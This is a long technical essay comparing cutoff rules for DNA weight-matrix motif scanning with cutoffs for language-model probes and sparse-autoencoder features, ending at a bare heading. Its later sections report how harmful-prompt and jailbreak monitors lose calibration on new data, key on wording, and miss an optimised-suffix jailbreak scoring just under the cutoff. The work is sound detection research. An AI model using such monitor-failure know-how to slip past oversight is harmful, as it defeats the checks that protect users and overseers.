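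Touzet and Varré also prove that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every matrix. Suppose an alphabet has two letters, and column i adds a whole number aᵢ to the score for one letter and nothing for the other. Deciding whether any word scores exactly t then means deciding whether some of these numbers add up to t, which is the NP-hard subset sum problem. For real motifs, their program avoids this difficulty by rounding coarsely at first, then more finely until the answer stops changing.

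The same recursion gives the distribution for true sites if the site probabilities pᵢ(b) replace q(b). It can also handle background letters that are not independent. The *matrix-distrib manual* (van Helden, Turatsinze and Thomas-Chollier) describes a version that keeps a separate set of totals for each possible run of preceding letters, so the probability of the next letter can depend on them. This helps with genomes such as that of *P. aeruginosa*, where neighbouring letters are far from independent.

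### Why motifs do not share a cutoff

A score of 5 bits always means that a word is 32 times as probable under the site model as under the background, but the error rates at a 5-bit cutoff depend on the motif. Suppose a second protein binds eight letters, and its matrix is the four-letter, ten-site matrix written out twice. A cutoff of 5 bits then passes 0.43% of background words and 88% of model-generated sites, compared with 1.6% and 71% for the four-letter matrix. A cutoff of 6 bits would still suit the longer motif, whose best word scores 11.5, but would reject every word for the shorter one.

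Because the score is a log likelihood ratio, the cutoff sets an upper limit on the false-positive rate. Words that score at least C bits are at least 2^C times as probable under the site model as under the background. Their total probability under the site model cannot exceed 1, so their total probability under the background cannot exceed 2^−C. For a cutoff of 5 bits, the limit is 3.1%, whatever the motif. The actual rate can be far lower, and the limit does not apply to missed sites.

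Two motifs of the same length can also need different cutoffs, because one may have stricter positions and so higher information content. Dabrowski, Dojer and colleagues (2015) note in *Optimally choosing PWM motif databases and sequence scanning approaches* that the developers of PATSER, an early scanning program, had already concluded that different motifs need different cutoffs for this reason.

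### Four rules for the cutoff

Biologists have several rules for setting a cutoff, and on the ten-site matrix they disagree.

| Rule | Setting | Cutoff (bits) | Words that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed p-value | at most 1% | 5.77 | 2 |
| Balanced errors | equal error rates over 21 windows | 5 | 4 |
| Fraction of the best score | 80% of the maximum | 4.61 | 4 |
| Prior odds | one window in 1,000 is a site | 9.96 | 0 |

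A fixed p-value gives every motif the same false positive rate. Kostka, Friedrich and colleagues (2014) point out in *motifDiverge* that this makes the numbers of matches comparable between transcription factors, since a vague motif would otherwise get more matches. But choosing a cutoff this way doesn't account for misses, and they warn that a strict p-value loses weak sites, some of which are functional in the cell.

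Dabrowski and colleagues tested ways of setting cutoffs on human data. Their true examples came from ChIP-seq, which finds where a protein binds the genome by sequencing the DNA attached to it. Their false examples included parts of genes and the regions next to the binding sites. To their surprise, using the same false positive rate for every motif gave the most uniform accuracy and depended least on a motif's information content. This is the best evidence for any of the four rules, but no rule can make a poor matrix accurate. They also calculated the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on a cutoff. With the neighbouring regions as false examples, the best matrix they compared for the protein USF1 reached 0.947, while the best for POU2F2 reached 0.513, barely above chance.

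The balanced rule takes both errors into account. Rahmann, Müller and Vingron (2003), in *On the Power of Profiles for Transcription Factor Binding Site Detection*, argued that biologists had concentrated on avoiding false positives and neglected the power to find true sites. Pape, Grossmann and colleagues (2006) use a version of their rule in *A New Statistical Model to Select Target Sequences Bound by Transcription Factors*. If α is the false positive rate for one window, the chance of at least one false positive in m windows is about

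αₘ = 1 − (1 − α)^m

They set m to 500 and look for the cutoff at which α₅₀₀ equals the false negative rate for a single site. Pape and colleagues call the choice of 500 arbitrary. If m were the full length of a long sequence, the cutoff would be so high that hardly anything would pass.

For the ten-site matrix, no cutoff balances the two error rates at m = 500. Even if only TAGC and TAGT pass, random DNA has a 98% chance of containing at least one of them, and the cutoff misses 58% of sites. The error rates balance only in a much shorter sequence of about 21 windows, where both are close to 29%. Pape and colleagues had the same problem with matrices that resemble the background, so for these they fixed α₅₀₀ at 10% instead of balancing the errors.

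Real motifs often perform poorly too. Rahmann and colleagues found that, with the false positive rate limited to 5% in sequences of length 500, only 19% of the motifs in TRANSFAC, a large database, would detect a true site with 95% probability. They called the results "disturbing". Short motifs cannot meet the 5% limit, because even a single exact six-letter word appears in 11% of random sequences of that length.

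Equal error rates are a convention, and a biologist who plans to test every match in the laboratory may care more about false positives. The software described in Bioconductor's guide *Using profileScoreDist* therefore lets the user choose a factor c and finds the cutoff where c × α₅₀₀ equals the false negative rate. The guide calls α₅₀₀ a "false discovery rate", but that term usually means the share of reported matches that are false, which can be very different from α₅₀₀.

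Setting the cutoff at a fraction of the best possible score, commonly 80%, requires no score distribution, but programs measure the fraction differently. For the ten-site matrix, 80% of the maximum score is 4.61 bits. PWMTools, a website for scanning genomes, instead places 0% at the lowest possible score and 100% at the highest. On that scale, 80% is 1.84 bits, and twice as many words pass. The lowest score depends heavily on the pseudocount, so the pseudocount affects this cutoff.

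*Genome-wide prediction of transcriptional regulatory elements of human promoters* shows that no single cutoff suits every motif well. Earlier studies had mostly used 0.8, 0.85 or 0.9 for every motif, on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. This study tested values from 0.7 to 1.0 for each motif and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with measured gene activity. The best values ranged from 0.72 for the protein p53 to 1.00 for CREB. Some of this spread may be noise, because one of the 16 values tested for each motif can come out best by chance.

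The prior-odds rule starts from the question a user usually wants answered, which is how likely it is that a given match is real. If a fraction π of windows are sites, Bayes' rule gives

log₂(odds that the window is a site) = score + log₂(π / (1 − π))

A window is equally likely to be a site or background when its score equals log₂((1 − π)/π), where π is the fraction of windows that are sites. For one site in 1,000 windows, this cutoff is 9.96 bits, more than any word can score with the ten-site matrix. If missing a site is as bad as eight false positives, the cutoff falls by log₂ 8 = 3 bits to 6.96, which is still above the matrix's maximum score.

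For rare sites, the even-odds cutoff nearly equals log₂(G/M), the number of bits needed to single out M sites among G positions. Known CRP sites score on average about four bits below this, so a window with that average score has at most about a 6% chance of being a site, before any other evidence.

The rule's weak point is π, which nobody knows in advance. *From biophysics to evolutionary genetics* models the binding energies of CRP across the *E. coli* genome as a mixture, with a fraction λ of functional sites and a fraction 1 − λ of background. The mixture gives the probability that a site with a given energy is functional, with λ serving as π. That probability also depends on the distributions assumed for both components.

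### False hits in a whole genome

The expected number of false hits is the number of positions scanned times the p-value. With the ten-site matrix and a cutoff of 5, a 500-letter promoter gives about eight false hits, and a genome of 3 billion letters gives 47 million on one strand. A stricter cutoff, with a p-value of 0.0001, still gives 300,000 in the genome. If the protein has 1,000 real sites and 800 of them score above it, only one match in 376 is real, even though the specificity is 99.99%.

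For most transcription factors, raising the cutoff cannot eliminate chance matches. The strictest possible detector accepts a single word, and in a random genome of 3 billion letters a given 14-letter word still occurs about 11 times. A word must be 16 letters long before the expected number of chance occurrences falls below one, and most sites are shorter than that. Biologists therefore need evidence from outside the window to find the real sites.

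The number of matches in a region is also evidence, since several sites close together are less likely to be accidents. Pape and colleagues calculate the probability of finding at least the observed number of hits by chance. Overlapping hits complicate this calculation. If a motif resembles a shifted copy of itself, one chance hit makes another nearby more likely, so false hits cluster, even though their average number is still the number of positions times the p-value at each position. Pape and colleagues scanned 3,681 letters near the human gene MEF2C and found two isolated hits and one overlapping pair for a protein called SRF. Three ways of counting these hits gave p-values of 0.042, 0.018 and 0.0076. They prefer the middle figure, which comes from their own model, but offer no biological evidence for it.

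### Calculated and observed distributions

A p-value calculated exactly from a background model can still be wrong for real DNA, which may not follow that model. Medina-Rivera and colleagues (2011), in *Theoretical and empirical quality assessment of transcription factor-binding motifs*, compared calculated distributions with the scores that matrices give to real sequences. Their program, matrix-quality, draws several curves for each matrix, showing what share of a set of sequences reaches each score. One is the theoretical curve for the background, and others come from known sites, DNA near genes, or regions where experiments have found the protein.

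Sites that went into the matrix get misleadingly high scores, because each one raised the scores of its own letters. *RSAT's matrix-quality manual* calls the resulting distribution "fake". The program instead leaves out one site at a time, together with any identical copies, and scores it with a matrix built from the rest. Nine of the ten invented sites score above 5 on the full matrix. When each is left out in turn, AAGT falls from 2.88 to 0.40 and TAGC from 5.77 to 4.37, and only the two copies of TAGT stay above 5. Removing identical copies is a severe test with so few sites, but nine out of ten was clearly too optimistic.

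A program can run a negative control by shuffling the columns of the matrix and scanning the same DNA again. A shuffled matrix keeps the letter preferences of the original but should match no real motif, so its scores ought to follow the theoretical curve. If the shuffled matrix's scores depart from the curve, the background model is probably wrong. If only the original matrix's scores do, the DNA probably contains real sites. The control works badly for motifs such as CCGCCC, because many shuffles produce nearly the same pattern.

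The program also measures the gap between the curves at each p-value. It takes the score that the DNA near genes reaches, subtracts the score expected from the background, and divides by the length of the matrix so that motifs do not show larger gaps just because they are longer. Medina-Rivera and colleagues applied the method to bacterial, yeast and mouse motifs. Some matrices in RegulonDB, a database for *E. coli*, predicted poorly, and proteins that regulate many genes gave different curves from those that regulate few. The researchers conclude that purely theoretical measures of quality, including information content, can fail on full genomes. *RhizoBindingSites, a Database of DNA-Binding Motifs in Nitrogen-Fixing Bacteria*, a later paper that used the program, reports a clear gap between theoretical and observed distributions for most of the matrices it checked, but does not show the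 data.

A gap between the curves can be used to set the cutoff. *Large-Scale Discovery of Promoter Motifs in Drosophila melanogaster* sorted the matches on one arm of a fruit fly chromosome into bins one bit wide and compared the number in each bin with the number expected from the background. It set the cutoff at the score where matches stopped being significantly more common than expected. This method uses real DNA but still relies on the background model. If the model underestimates how often a pattern occurs by chance, the extra matches will be counted as evidence of real sites.

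### Prior odds for a network feature

Most of these rules apply less well when the score comes from an activation. An activation has no best possible score, so a cutoff set as a fraction of the maximum has to use the highest score seen so far. The column-by-column recursion also has no direct equivalent, because the coordinates are continuous and depend on each other.

Under the Gaussian model, a p-value is still easy to calculate. For the two-dimensional probe with independent coordinates, a cutoff of zero passes 13% of background activations and 87% of those containing the concept. Raising the cutoff to 4.4 reduces the false positive rate to 0.1%, but only 20% of the activations containing the concept still pass. This calculation assumes that the scores follow a Gaussian even far out in the tail. The alternative is to score activations that lack the concept and count how many pass, which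 takes many examples. If the true false positive rate is one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 such activations has a 37% chance of containing no false positives.

The prior-odds rule also applies to neural network features, because it requires only a likelihood ratio and a base rate. For Arabic script the base rate is 0.13%, and multiplying it by Bricken and colleagues' ratio, P(s | Arabic) / P(s), gives the probability that the text is Arabic. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.0013 = 769, or 9.6 bits.

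| Score (bits) | Probability that the text is Arabic |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% |
| 5 | 4.2% |
| 8.6 | 50% |
| 9 | 67% |
| 9.6 | 100% |

A score of zero means that the string is no more likely to be Arabic than a randomly chosen piece of text. Even odds require a score of 8.6 bits, and certainty is just one bit higher. (With non-Arabic text in the denominator, as in a true log-odds score, even odds would require 9.6 bits and the score would have no upper limit.) A cutoff of zero does little harm for Arabic, because only fragments of split characters score between the two extremes. For a concept with less clear-cut evidence, it would accept strings that are almost certainly something else.

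The SAE feature for Arabic has a built-in cutoff, but only a quarter of the tokens that barely pass it are Arabic. A user who wants every accepted token to have at least a 50% chance of being Arabic has to set a higher cutoff.

The feature's overall precision of 81% also applies only to one mixture of text. At that mixture's base rate of 0.13%, it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3,300. Suppose the cutoff and the feature's error rates stay the same and only the amount of Arabic changes. In a collection that is 10% Arabic, 99.7% of the flagged tokens would be Arabic, but in one with a single Arabic token per 100,000, only about 3% would be. Precision could also change if the feature responds differently to new text.

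## Whether an activation cutoff holds on new data

Biologists can use a background model to recalculate a weight matrix's false positive rate for each new genome, but most activation cutoffs have no such model. The same cutoff can therefore give a false positive rate several times higher on new data, with nothing in the detector to show the change.

### Where the cutoffs come from

In a ReLU SAE, a feature is active when its score plus its bias is above zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness of this rule. If a feature's score is high when the concept is present and low but sometimes positive when it is absent, a cutoff of zero produces some false positives. Lowering the bias would remove them, but it would also reduce the feature's activity when the concept is present, which makes the reconstruction worse.

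Their solution, the JumpReLU SAE, learns a separate cutoff θ for each feature. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a price λ for every active feature. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that raising the cutoff changes the average loss at the rate

(B(θ) − λ) × p(θ)

where p(θ) is the density of activations that score exactly θ, and B(θ) is how much the feature improves the reconstruction of those activations on average. The cutoff stops moving when B(θ) = λ, which is where a barely active feature is just worth its price. Error rates do not enter the calculation.

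In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use TopK SAEs, which keep the k most active features for each token. With k = 32 and a dictionary of 12,288 features, the average feature is active on 0.26% of tokens, whatever the text. A single feature can be active far more often, and a token with little content still gets 32 features. Gao and colleagues suspect that fixing only the average number of features per token would be better.

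In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) keep the n × k highest scores in a batch of n activations. In one of their SAEs, some tokens have a single active feature and others more than 80. Because a token's features then depend on which other texts are in the batch, Bussmann et al. switch after training to one cutoff for all features. They estimate it by averaging the lowest score kept in each batch over many batches. This cutoff comes from a distribution of scores, but for every concept that distribution mixes cases where the concept is present with cases where it is absent. The average number of active features can also differ from k on new text.

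A logistic regression probe has a default cutoff at a score of zero, where the estimated probability of the concept is 0.5. If the Gaussian model holds and the classes are equally common, the false positive and false negative rates are equal at this cutoff, but that shared rate could be 1% or 30%. The default can also be far from the best choice. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts on datasets left out of their training and reports the highest F1, 0.848, at a probability cutoff of 0.01, compared with 0.793 at 0.5.

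To control the false positive rate, a researcher has to tune the cutoff on examples that lack the concept. For a rate of 5%, the researcher sets the cutoff so that 5% of these examples score above it. This is the empirical version of the biologists' fixed p-value, and the rate holds for new examples from the same source, within sampling error. That error can be large. With 200 examples, the cutoff depends on the ten highest scores, and Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Beyond AUROC* that chance alone could produce a measured rate of up to about 9%.

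| Cutoff | Rule | What the rule controls |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | score plus bias above zero | reconstruction and total activity |
| JumpReLU | learned value for each feature | reconstruction and number of active features |
| TopK | k highest scores per token | exact number of active features |
| BatchTopK | one value for all features | average number of active features on training data |
| Probe default | probability above one half | no error rate |
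| Tuned value | quantile of scores without the concept | false positive rate on similar data |

### Harmful requests in a second dataset

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested both a default and a tuned cutoff on new prompts. The probes were logistic regressions that detect harmful requests from a language model's activations, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos used XSTest to train a probe for each of four models. XSTest contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is not.

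The test set had 2,474 prompts from other sources. OR-Bench supplied 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 benign ones that sound harmful, and the Alpaca dataset supplied 500 ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of each group that the probes flagged at the default cutoff and, in the last column, at a cutoff that catches 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

| Model | Ordinary, default | Benign but alarming, default | Toxic, default | Toxic, 90% cutoff |
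|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3% | 29% | 67% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 35% | 59% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3% | 42% | 70% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 29% | 81% | 34% |

At the default cutoff, the false positive rate depends almost entirely on which benign prompts the probe receives. If 1% of the benign prompts sent to Qwen2.5-14B sounded alarming and the rest were ordinary, the probe would flag 3.4% of all the benign prompts. If half sounded alarming, it would flag 22.5%. Erill and O'Neill found something similar in *P. aeruginosa*, where runs of A and T resembled Fur sites but were not.

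The cutoff that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Tsatsos attributes the drop to lower scores on OR-Bench prompts, but the figures probably exaggerate the problem. This cutoff catches fewer toxic prompts than the default cutoff of zero, so it must be above zero. A cutoff that catches 90% of unsafe prompts the probe has not seen should be below zero, because at the accuracy Tsatsos measured, a cutoff of zero would catch only about 82% of them under the Gaussian model. The cutoff was probably set on the same XSTest prompts used to train the probe, and training had pushed their scores up. A position weight matrix likewise gives inflated scores to the binding sites it was built from. The results at the default cutoff do not have this problem.

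### How a ranking survives when the cutoff fails

Researchers often summarise a detector by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Tsatsos applied the same probes, unchanged, to two successors of each model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs). On XSTest, the AUC started at 0.88–0.93 and changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

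The cutoff did not transfer as well as the probes' ranking of prompts. On OR-Bench, the probes' AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.042 when they were applied to the distilled models. But at the default cutoff, they flagged 38–68% of benign but alarming prompts, up from 29–42%.

A simple shift can produce this combination. If a successor adds the same vector v to every activation, the probe's score changes from w·x + c to w·x + c + w·v. Every prompt gains the same amount, w·v, so the order stays the same while more prompts pass the cutoff. Under the Gaussian model,

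AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the two mean scores in standard deviations, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.75 corresponds to d = 0.95. A cutoff halfway between the means then flags 32% of benign and 68% of harmful prompts. If all scores rise by half a standard deviation, the same cutoff flags 51% and 84%, and the AUC is still 0.75. Tsatsos does not report how the scores moved, so a change in their spread may also have contributed.

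The ranking also held up even though the line from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt turned by 17° to 35° between each model and its successors. If the two classes form round Gaussian clouds, turning this line by an angle θ multiplies d by cos θ. For 30° the factor is 0.87, which lowers an AUC of 0.90 only to 0.87. The probes kept even more of the separation on the distilled models, between 88% and 98%, perhaps because some of the rotation was at right angles to their weights and so did not affect the score.

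Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found the same pattern when they changed the data instead of the model. They built difference-of-means detectors for violations of written rules in 20 regulatory domains and tested each detector on all the other domains. The detectors ranked cases almost as well in new domains, with an average AUC of 0.943 compared with 0.952 within a domain. A cutoff set for 5% false positives in one domain gave a median of 7% in the others, but the rate was 26% or higher in one in twenty domain pairs. A classifier that used only the words of the cases reached an AUC of 0.896 on this benchmark, so the ranking may transfer partly because violations in different domains share a vocabulary.

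Biologists face the same problem with gene activity in tumours. *REDE* (2026), which compares nine groups of patients, reports that differences between measuring platforms or patient groups can shift tumour and healthy samples across a fixed cutoff together without changing their ranking.

But rankings do not always transfer to new data. When Tsatsos's probes were tested on OR-Bench instead of XSTest, their AUC fell from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84, even on the models they were trained on. Scores for the two kinds of prompt the probes were meant to separate overlapped more, and changing the cutoff cannot correct that.

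### Probes that respond to wording

A ranking can fail on new data because the probe relies on something that merely accompanied the concept in the training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to separate malicious from harmless prompts in seven language models. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two other collections, AdvBench and HarmBench.

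To find out what the classifiers responded to, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with harmless content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers recognised only 8–37% of these rewritten prompts as benign, but 83–100% once GPT-4o had rephrased them to no longer follow the same instruction pattern. The classifiers also responded to individual words, since they flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest. The language models classified at least 96% of prompts correctly when asked directly, so they could make a distinction that the classifiers missed.

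Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed cutoff instead of AUC, which makes it hard to tell a bad ranking from a bad cutoff. Some of their results suggest a bad ranking. In Gemma-3-27B, one classifier flagged 16.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench but 20.8% of the ordinary instructions in the Dolly dataset. A lower cutoff would catch more of HarmBench, but it would probably flag more of Dolly too.

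Tsatsos's probes seem to have benefited from training on XSTest, where the alarming words occur in both classes and so predict the label poorly. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.88–0.93 for the probes. On OR-Bench, its AUC was 0.640, and the probes' advantage ranged from 0.20 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, the latter within the margin of error.

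### Separation between concepts in SAEs

SAEs might make cutoffs more reliable if their features separated concepts better than the original activations do. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured this separation for single neurons and SAE features. For each one, they estimated how its activity is distributed under each of k concepts, such as the four topics of a news dataset. If f₁ to fₖ are these distributions, M is their average and H is entropy, the separation is

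D = √[(H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k]

D is 0 when all distributions are identical and 1 when none overlap. The average D for neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-2B ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 across five datasets. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 features, and from 0.45 to 0.71 for one with about 65,000. Part of the SAEs' higher D may come from the scoring rule, which gives a feature a D of 1 if it is active for only one concept. SAE features are inactive most of the time, so they can meet this condition more easily than neurons.

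Even in the SAEs, different word classes shared some of their most active features. Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 most active neurons or features for each of four word classes, such as nouns and verbs. About 38% of the neurons appeared on all four lists, compared with about 18% of the features in the smaller SAE.

Like AUC, D would stay the same if a constant were added to every activity, although this could push many examples over a fixed cutoff. Fereidouni and colleagues did not test cutoffs on new data. They used the distributions to remove a concept from a model, reducing each activity in proportion to the probability that the concept had caused it. They calculated this probability assuming that all concepts are equally common, so a detector for a rare concept would have to correct it for the base rate.

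### Estimating the background again

A probe's cutoff can be reset for new data, without changing the probe's weights, by scoring examples from that data that lack the concept and placing the cutoff at the desired quantile of their scores. This corresponds to recalculating the background for a new genome.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether cutoffs hold on new data for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. One detector was a logistic regression probe trained on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. They first set its cutoff for 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly. Then they reset it on about 1,000 benign prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, and measured the false positive rate on 500 others from the same source. The detection rate is averaged over twelve types of jailbreak.

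| Model | False positives, Dolly cutoff | Detection, Dolly cutoff | False positives, new cutoff | Detection, new cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 88.0% | 3.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 76.5% | 2.8% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 76.5% | about 5% | 40.3% |

The new cutoff brought the false positive rate down to the target or below. Detection also fell, because the earlier detection rates had depended on flagging far more than 5% of benign prompts. With a 1% target, the probe detected only 19–42% of jailbreaks. The source of the calibration prompts mattered more than their number. For another detector, a cutoff set on equally few real-user prompts gave fewer false positives than the Dolly cutoff.

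Some users may want a cutoff with a safety margin, so that an unlucky calibration sample does not push the false-positive rate over the target. The margin means the monitor catches fewer cases. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor of AI agents had an AUC of 0.957 and caught 64% of its target cases at a cutoff certified to keep false positives within 5%.

The repair needs examples known to lack the concept, and unlabelled data may include some that have it. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's prompts are jailbreaks and an operator sets the cutoff so that 1% of all prompts score above it. Even if every jailbreak scored higher than every other prompt, the cutoff would miss half of the jailbreaks. In a genome, binding sites for most proteins are too rare to distort the background this much.

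A new background also contains no information about how the positives will score. Tehabsim and colleagues tested SAA, a jailbreak that adds an optimised string of characters to a request, on a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of labelled reference prompts. On Llama-2, MTK ranked SAA prompts above benign ones with an AUC of 0.942. Under the Gaussian model, a cutoff with 5% false positives should therefore catch about 72% of the SAA prompts, but it caught 11%. Their scores were nearly identical and mostly just below the cutoff, so relaxing the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% caught them all. Detection was also 11% in a new set with 850 different requests, so the low rate was not due to the original SAA prompts all making the same request.

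If positives and negatives overlap more in the new data, a better cutoff can recover only part of the loss. Under the Gaussian model, if the cutoffs of Tsatsos's probes were reset to flag 5% of the benign but alarming prompts in OR-Bench, the probes would catch only about 15–41% of the toxic ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) measured a similar limit with pairs of closely matched harmless and harmful prompts. Probes that had an AUC above 0.99 on their original task had an AUC of only 0.70–0.86 on these pairs, and choosing a new cutoff with labelled pairs still left an error rate of 23–33%.

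When the positives change, the detector itself may need new examples, just as a biologist would rebuild a matrix after finding sites of a different form. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA, then reset the cutoff. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven jailbreaks fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

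## Why fixed windows fail

A weight matrix has one column for each position of the motif, so when a site has one extra letter, some of its letters are scored against the wrong columns. Changing the score cutoff cannot correct this misalignment.

TAGC scores 5.77 bits with the matrix for the ten invented sites. Inserting a C after the A gives TACGC, which contains two four-letter windows. TACG scores −3.27, because no known site has C in the third position or G in the fourth. ACGC scores −2.48, because the G and the final C are in the right columns but the first two letters are wrong.

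Most of the score lost to an insertion is lost because letters shift out of their columns. Replacing the G of TAGC with a C, which gives TACC, affects only one column and leaves a score of 1.12. An insertion in the middle of a twelve-letter site misaligns six columns, whether the window is aligned with the first half of the site or the second.

To accept TACGC, a biologist would have to lower the cutoff to −2.48. Of the 256 possible words, 50 score at least that high, so the detector would flag about 20% of random DNA.

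### Gaps of variable length in real sites

*E. coli* promoters have two elements, with the consensus sequences TATAAT and TTGACA. Biologists call them −10 and −35 because they lie about 10 and 35 letters before the point where copying starts. The letters between them are rarely conserved, but their number matters because one flexible subunit of the copying enzyme has to reach both elements. A gap of 17 letters puts the centres of the two elements on the same side of the double helix, about two turns apart.

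Many promoters have a gap that isn't 17 letters long. *Transcription Initiation by Mix and Match Elements*, a review, cites an early count of 112 promoters in which 50% had a gap of 17 letters, 20% had 16 and 20% had 18, and a later count in which 44% had 17. *Quantitative contribution of the spacer length in the supercoiling-sensitivity of bacterial promoters* puts the share with 17 letters at only 27%, with most of the others between 15 and 19. By any of these counts, a single matrix that covered both elements and a 17-letter gap would be misaligned with at least half of the promoters.

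Promoters with nonstandard spacing can still work. In *The bacterial promoter spacer modulates promoter strength and timing*, Klein, Teufel and colleagues (2021) placed random spacers of 12 to 23 letters between two fixed elements and measured how much of a fluorescent protein the cells made. They tested 96 clones for each length. Output peaked at 17 letters but was high from 15 to 19. It was lower with longer spacers and lowest with spacers under 15, but even those produced more protein than random DNA did.

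A variable gap also distorts the matrix when biologists build it. In *Anatomy of Escherichia coli σ70 promoters*, Shultzaberger, Chen and colleagues (2006) aligned several hundred promoters by their −10 elements and found only weak conservation where the −35 should be, because the differing gaps left the −35 elements out of line with one another.

The blur can be severe. Suppose every promoter had a perfect TTGACA, half at the usual distance, a quarter one letter nearer and a quarter one letter further. The column for G would then contain half G, a quarter T and a quarter A, so it would have 0.5 bits of information instead of 2. All six columns together would have 4.7 bits instead of 12.

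To recover the −35 elements, Shultzaberger and colleagues searched six gap lengths in each promoter and subtracted a penalty for unusual gaps, which is a simple way to let the length vary. They found a −35 with a positive score in 421 of 559 promoters. Some of these may be chance matches, since the best of six positions is more likely than a single position to score above zero.

The gap between the Shine-Dalgarno sequence and the start codon, usually AUG, also varies. *Initiation at AUGUG and GUGUG sequences can lead to translation* (Kohl, Kompatscher and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical gap of about 4 to 8 letters. *Translation initiation in Escherichia coli* (Ringquist, Shinedling and colleagues, 1992) reports that each Shine-Dalgarno sequence tested needed a minimum distance from the start codon, but that the gap "could be rather long". *Anatomy of Escherichia coli Ribosome Binding Sites*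 (Shultzaberger, Bucheimer and colleagues, 2001) models 569 verified sites and treats the distance as a variable with its own distribution.

Some of this variation depends on where one starts measuring. Different Shine-Dalgarno sequences pair with different parts of the ribosome's RNA, so their distances from the start codon differ even when the ribosome sits in the same place. Measured from the end of the ribosome's RNA, most start codons are 13 or 14 letters away. But Kohl and colleagues list five genes that start with AUG and have GGAG as their only Shine-Dalgarno match, and even by this measure their distances range from 12 to 15 letters. The variable gap may be one reason the 1982 perceptron gave the Shine-Dalgarno region lower weights than the start codon. Another is that many *E. coli* genes have no Shine-Dalgarno sequence.

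Fixed length is a better assumption for transcription factors. In *Variable structure motifs for transcription factor binding sites*, Reid, Evans and colleagues (2010) name p53, the Stat family and Pit-1 as proteins that bind sites of more than one length, but suspect that such proteins are a minority. Pit-1 activates genes at sites with one spacing and represses them at sites with another, so the length of the site also carries information.

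### From token scores to one verdict

Prompts vary in length far more than binding sites do, from a few tokens to about a million. A linear probe gives each token j a score sⱼ, and a monitor has to pool these scores into one number before it can flag or pass the prompt. For a prompt of n tokens, four common rules are:

| Rule | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Maximum | the largest sⱼ |
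| Exponential moving average (EMA) | the largest Eⱼ, where Eⱼ = α·sⱼ + (1 − α)·Eⱼ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average of k consecutive scores |

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) proposed the EMA rule for probes, with α = 0.5. The current token gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and the last four together 94%, so the rule behaves like a very short window whose weights taper off. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the maximum of rolling means, with a window of 40 tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses a default window of 10 tokens.

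Taking the maximum of rolling means is similar to scanning DNA with a weight matrix and keeping the best-scoring window. However, the matrix has different weights for each position, while the probe applies the same weights to every token, so an inserted token does not misalign the others. If ten tokens in a row each score +5 and a token that scores −1 is inserted in the middle, the best ten-token window still averages 4.4.

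The order of scoring and pooling also matters when pooling takes the maximum. With a linear probe, averaging the activations before scoring gives the same result as averaging the scores. But taking the maximum of each coordinate before scoring produces a vector that mixes several tokens and may resemble none of them, so its score can differ from the highest token score.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) measured the effect in detectors for hallucinations, which are false statements made by a language model. When the detectors pooled raw activations, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of twelve settings. When a small network processed each token before pooling, the maximum did better in all twelve. In one setting, its AUC rose from 0.880 to 0.937, while the mean's AUC barely changed, from 0.913 to 0.911.

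### Dilution and false alarms

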